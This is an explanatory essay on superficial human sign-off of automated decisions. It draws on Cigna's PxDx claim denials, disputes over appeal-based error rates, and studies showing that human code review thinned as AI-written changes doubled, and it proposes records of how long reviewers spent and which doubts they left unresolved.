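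In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. That is about 100 hours in total for all the doctors. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Spending one minute on each would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly a full working year.

The denials were worthwhile because they were fast. An ordinary medical review can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list. Officials expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review by a doctor would have cost more than that.

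PxDx applies fixed rules, and Cigna (2023) describes it as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", so the case is not evidence about the accuracy of AI. PxDx also denies claims, while the screening software discussed earlier clears healthy patients. The case matters here because a doctor's signature on a letter suggests that the doctor has thought about the patient. If the former employees are right, the software had already determined the outcome and the signature added nothing. A doctor could also sign the output of a much better system without thinking about the patient, and the patient would have no way to tell.

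Cigna disputes this account. It says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, that PxDx denials are less than 1% of all its claims, and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for them. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't provide another figure. It says directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Even by Cigna's account, directors did not routinely read patients' medical records.

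### The lawsuit and the rules

The patients filed that lawsuit in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed their main claim, for benefits under their plans, but allowed two others to proceed, that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and that it broke California's unfair competition law. According to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and the court had set the trial for November 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the patients asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people. The court has not yet decided whether the reviews were lawful.

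The patients rely partly on a California statute that they read as requiring licensed physicians, not computers, to decide what is medically necessary. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, now explicitly bars software from denying care as medically unnecessary and requires a licensed professional to consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The Act covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its system is too simple to count as AI. Arizona and Maryland passed related laws in 2025. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run plans for older and disabled Americans, have also required insurers to base decisions on the individual patient since 2024.

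The California and federal rules require a doctor to make every decision, but they do not set a minimum time for a review. An insurer can therefore meet this requirement without making clear how much the doctor has to read before a signature counts as a decision.

### Why successful appeals are a poor measure of error

Few patients appeal a denial, so the share of appeals that succeed is an unreliable measure of the system's error rate, although critics of insurers often use it that way.

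Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one patient who appealed. He had bone pain, his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his record and found that the test had been necessary. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If van Terheyden had paid the bill instead of appealing, the denial would have looked correct.

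In Medicare Advantage, the success rate of appeals leaves the overall share of wrong refusals largely unknown. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that these plans refused 3.2 million requests for care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. That is about 120 appeals and 96 reversals per 1,000 refusals. The share of refusals that were wrong could therefore range from about 9.6%, if all 880 unappealed refusals were correct, to 97.6%, if all 880 were mistaken.

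The range is even wider in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how many days of care a patient should need. News stories have said it has a "90% error rate". The lawsuit bases that figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980.

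The success rate of appeals probably exaggerates the error rate, because patients are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case and a doctor willing to help. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or decide that a small bill isn't worth the trouble. The people who judge appeals also make mistakes, as van Terheyden's first appeal suggests.

Appeals can also succeed because they bring in new information. Cigna says its directors would reverse a denial if the patient supplied evidence that the test was necessary. The original denial might then have been reasonable given only the codes, but more information could have removed the doubt, and the patient's file might have contained that information.

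Comparing insurers by their reversal rates is also unreliable, because appeal rates vary widely. PBS News Hour reports federal data for 2021 showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials. ProPublica quotes a congressional committee chair who put the share of denials appealed in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans at about one in five. An insurer could also lower its reversal rate by making appeals so tedious that fewer people with good cases appeal.

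To estimate the real error rate, an insurer would need to audit a random sample of claims, including denials that nobody appealed. The sample would also need to include approved claims, because patients don't appeal when a claim is wrongly approved.

### Twice as many changes to the code

Programmers usually submit their work as a "pull request", a proposed change that a colleague reviews before the team merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to these reviews at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

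| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, submitted changes per developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. Some of that increase had causes other than AI. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. This estimate is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

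The company also had more developers by then, so the number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Before, about 110 of every 1,000 changes had no human review. At the later share, 3,100 changes would include about 990 without one, nine times as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

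Reviewers do not seem to have been especially careless with AI-written changes. A study by He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. People were about as likely to review changes that the company's records labelled as AI-written as they were to review the others. They wrote about 9% more comments on the labelled changes, which took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The decline in review affected changes in general, which by April 2026 were about 90% AI-written.

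### Did quality hold?

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, fell a little too. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Perhaps quality held, since the AI may have written sound code and the automated reviews may have caught many of the faults that people used to find.

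Many defects may also not have surfaced yet. The share of AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025, so many of them had been in use for less than six months when the data ended. Faults that appear only under heavy load, or when someone tries to extend the code, could take longer to emerge. A high merge rate could mean good code or lenient reviewers, so it can't show whether defects remain.

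The revert rate can even fall when the code is no better. Suppose a team always undoes 2% of its changes two months after submitting them. It submits 1,000 changes in January and 1,500 in March. In March it undoes 20 of the January changes, which is 1.3% of March's total. The rate appears to have fallen by a third because the volume grew before the faults emerged.

Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. By He and colleagues' estimate, bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, while all changes grew to 1.8 times. The extra fixes could be for old faults that developers finally had time to repair or for new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers had no records of which faults the fixes addressed and say they cannot rule out a decline in quality.

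### Other companies and open-source projects

The trend extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of changes. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The gap may therefore reflect which people use AI most rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

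Studies of open-source software seem to disagree about how common unreviewed AI changes are. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the changes that AI agents submitted to popular projects. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged changes that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merges almost no changes without review, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

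Part of the disagreement may come from whether researchers count changes or projects. Suppose nine projects each merge 100 changes and review them all, while a tenth merges 2,000 and reviews none. Then 69% of all changes are unreviewed, yet the typical project reviews everything. A user of the tenth project should care about the 69%, while someone asking how most teams behave should look at the typical project.

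Skipping a review can also be a sensible choice. Projects that merged some AI changes without review did so for 69% of changes to tests but only 25% of bug fixes, which suggests that they were saving their attention for riskier code. As *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* points out, someone may also have read a change without recording a review. Conversely, a recorded approval doesn't prove that anyone read the code.

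### What reviewers say they would do with a doubt

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about reviewing a change when one part is probably not wrong but the reviewer can't verify it in the time available. Participants chose what they would typically do if a person had written the change and what they would do if an AI had.

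| Response | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence first | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| It varies | about 5% | about 5% |

Reviewers say they would be much stricter with AI-written changes and would trust different evidence. Tests that cover the risky behaviour would usually satisfy 41.0% of reviewers when a human wrote the change, but only 23.8% when an AI did. The share who would want to reason through the critical cases themselves rises from 28.5% for human-written changes to 55.2% for AI-written ones. Some participants explained that an AI's tests may be superficial, or that there is no author who can say what the code is meant to do.

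These are stated intentions, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Time to reason through every critical case is hard to find when the number of changes per reviewer has doubled. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were merged about as often as others of similar size, so there is no sign that reviewers there rejected them more often. This doesn't contradict the survey, since a reviewer can block a change and approve it once the doubt is resolved.

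The survey also did not list approving the change without comment as a possible response, although people at that company handled about half of all changes that way. Some of those silent approvals must have been for code that the reviewer fully understood, but others may have hidden the kind of doubt that the survey asked about, and nobody can tell afterwards which were which.

Blocking a change keeps doubt visible only while the block lasts, though it sounds safer than approving with a note. If the reviewer gives in to a deadline, the record may end with an ordinary approval. A note such as "I could not test what happens when two users save at once" would stay with the code. Few reviewers say they would leave one on an AI-written change, although such notes would be most useful where no author can explain the code later.

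### Why it is easier to agree

Agreeing usually takes less work than disagreeing. A reviewer can approve a change with one click, but to reject it she has to find a fault, describe it and perhaps argue with a colleague. This difference matters more as her caseload grows.

Employers can add to the pressure by tracking how many cases employees handle or how closely they follow the software. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, set a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days that the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, which gave them a strong reason to agree with the software even when they had good evidence that a patient needed a longer stay.

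Fear of a lawsuit can have a similar effect. In a mock-jury study, 282 participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality after overruling an AI that correctly flagged it. About 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had first read it without the AI and then again with it.

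More than half of the participants therefore blamed the radiologist even after two readings. A radiologist who expects this reaction may order further tests on a flagged patient against her own judgement, because overruling the AI creates evidence that someone could later use against her. If she follows a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary test but is less likely to sue. The participants were judging an invented case in which the AI was right, so the study can't show how often real radiologists give in to this pressure. It suggests that a hospital could reduce the pressure by having radiologists record their own reading first.

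### What a record of approval needs

A name and a date are enough to establish who is responsible for a decision, but they don't show how much doubt remains. A record of that doubt has to include who reviewed what, how long they spent, and what they left unresolved.

| | Usual record | Record that keeps doubt visible |
|---|---|---|
| Who looked | A name or account | The person who examined the case and can explain the decision |
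| At what | Seldom stated | The documents, images or code examined, and any that were unavailable |
| For how long | The time of approval | The time spent on this case |
| What was left unresolved | Usually blank | Each open question, or a statement that there were none |

A useful record for van Terheyden's blood test might read: "I read the claim and the coverage policy for 40 seconds. I did not open the medical record. I did not resolve whether the patient's symptoms justify the test without an earlier diagnosis." Anyone who read this would see that the denial was provisional and that his medical record might settle the question. Cigna says that its letters gave the specific reason for a denial, the policy behind it and instructions for an appeal. That information helps a patient challenge the rule, but it doesn't show whether a doctor has considered his case.

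The survey of code reviewers suggests that people want more than a name. Only about 13% chose a named maintenance owner as one of the most useful things to have before a review, whether the change was human-written or AI-written. But 33.9% chose a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" for AI-written changes, compared with 16.3% for human-written ones. Rahman and colleagues propose that review tools also separate tests that an AI merely generated from tests whose expected results someone has checked, and mark claims that nobody has verified. Nobody has yet shown that such records lead to better decisions.

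Time is the easiest part of a review to record, but also the easiest to misread. Two seconds may be enough to reject a duplicate claim, and a case can stay open on a screen while the reviewer is away. If an employer sets a minimum time, people will learn to wait before they click. Time is more informative across many cases. Nobody could tell from one denial letter that its author had signed 121,000 of them in two months, but that total makes it impossible to believe the author reviewed them carefully.

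The list of unresolved questions is the most valuable part and the hardest to obtain. Experts have a reason to leave it blank, because a future plaintiff can quote a written doubt, and a blank field lets them say they saw no problem. An organisation that wants honest entries therefore has to treat recording a doubt as part of good work and act on it, for example by sending the case to a colleague. It also has to tell the patient, family doctor or programmer who will rely on the decision about the doubt.

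A record like this takes perhaps a minute to write, so nobody could keep one for every case at the volume Cigna's doctors handled. If an organisation can't spare that minute, and the law allows automated decisions, it should say that software made the decision under a stated rule and that no person examined the case. For software teams, He and colleagues recommend something similar: deciding in advance which changes need no human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. A "not reviewed" label gives the people who rely on the decision a reason to check it, which a signature would discourage them from doing.
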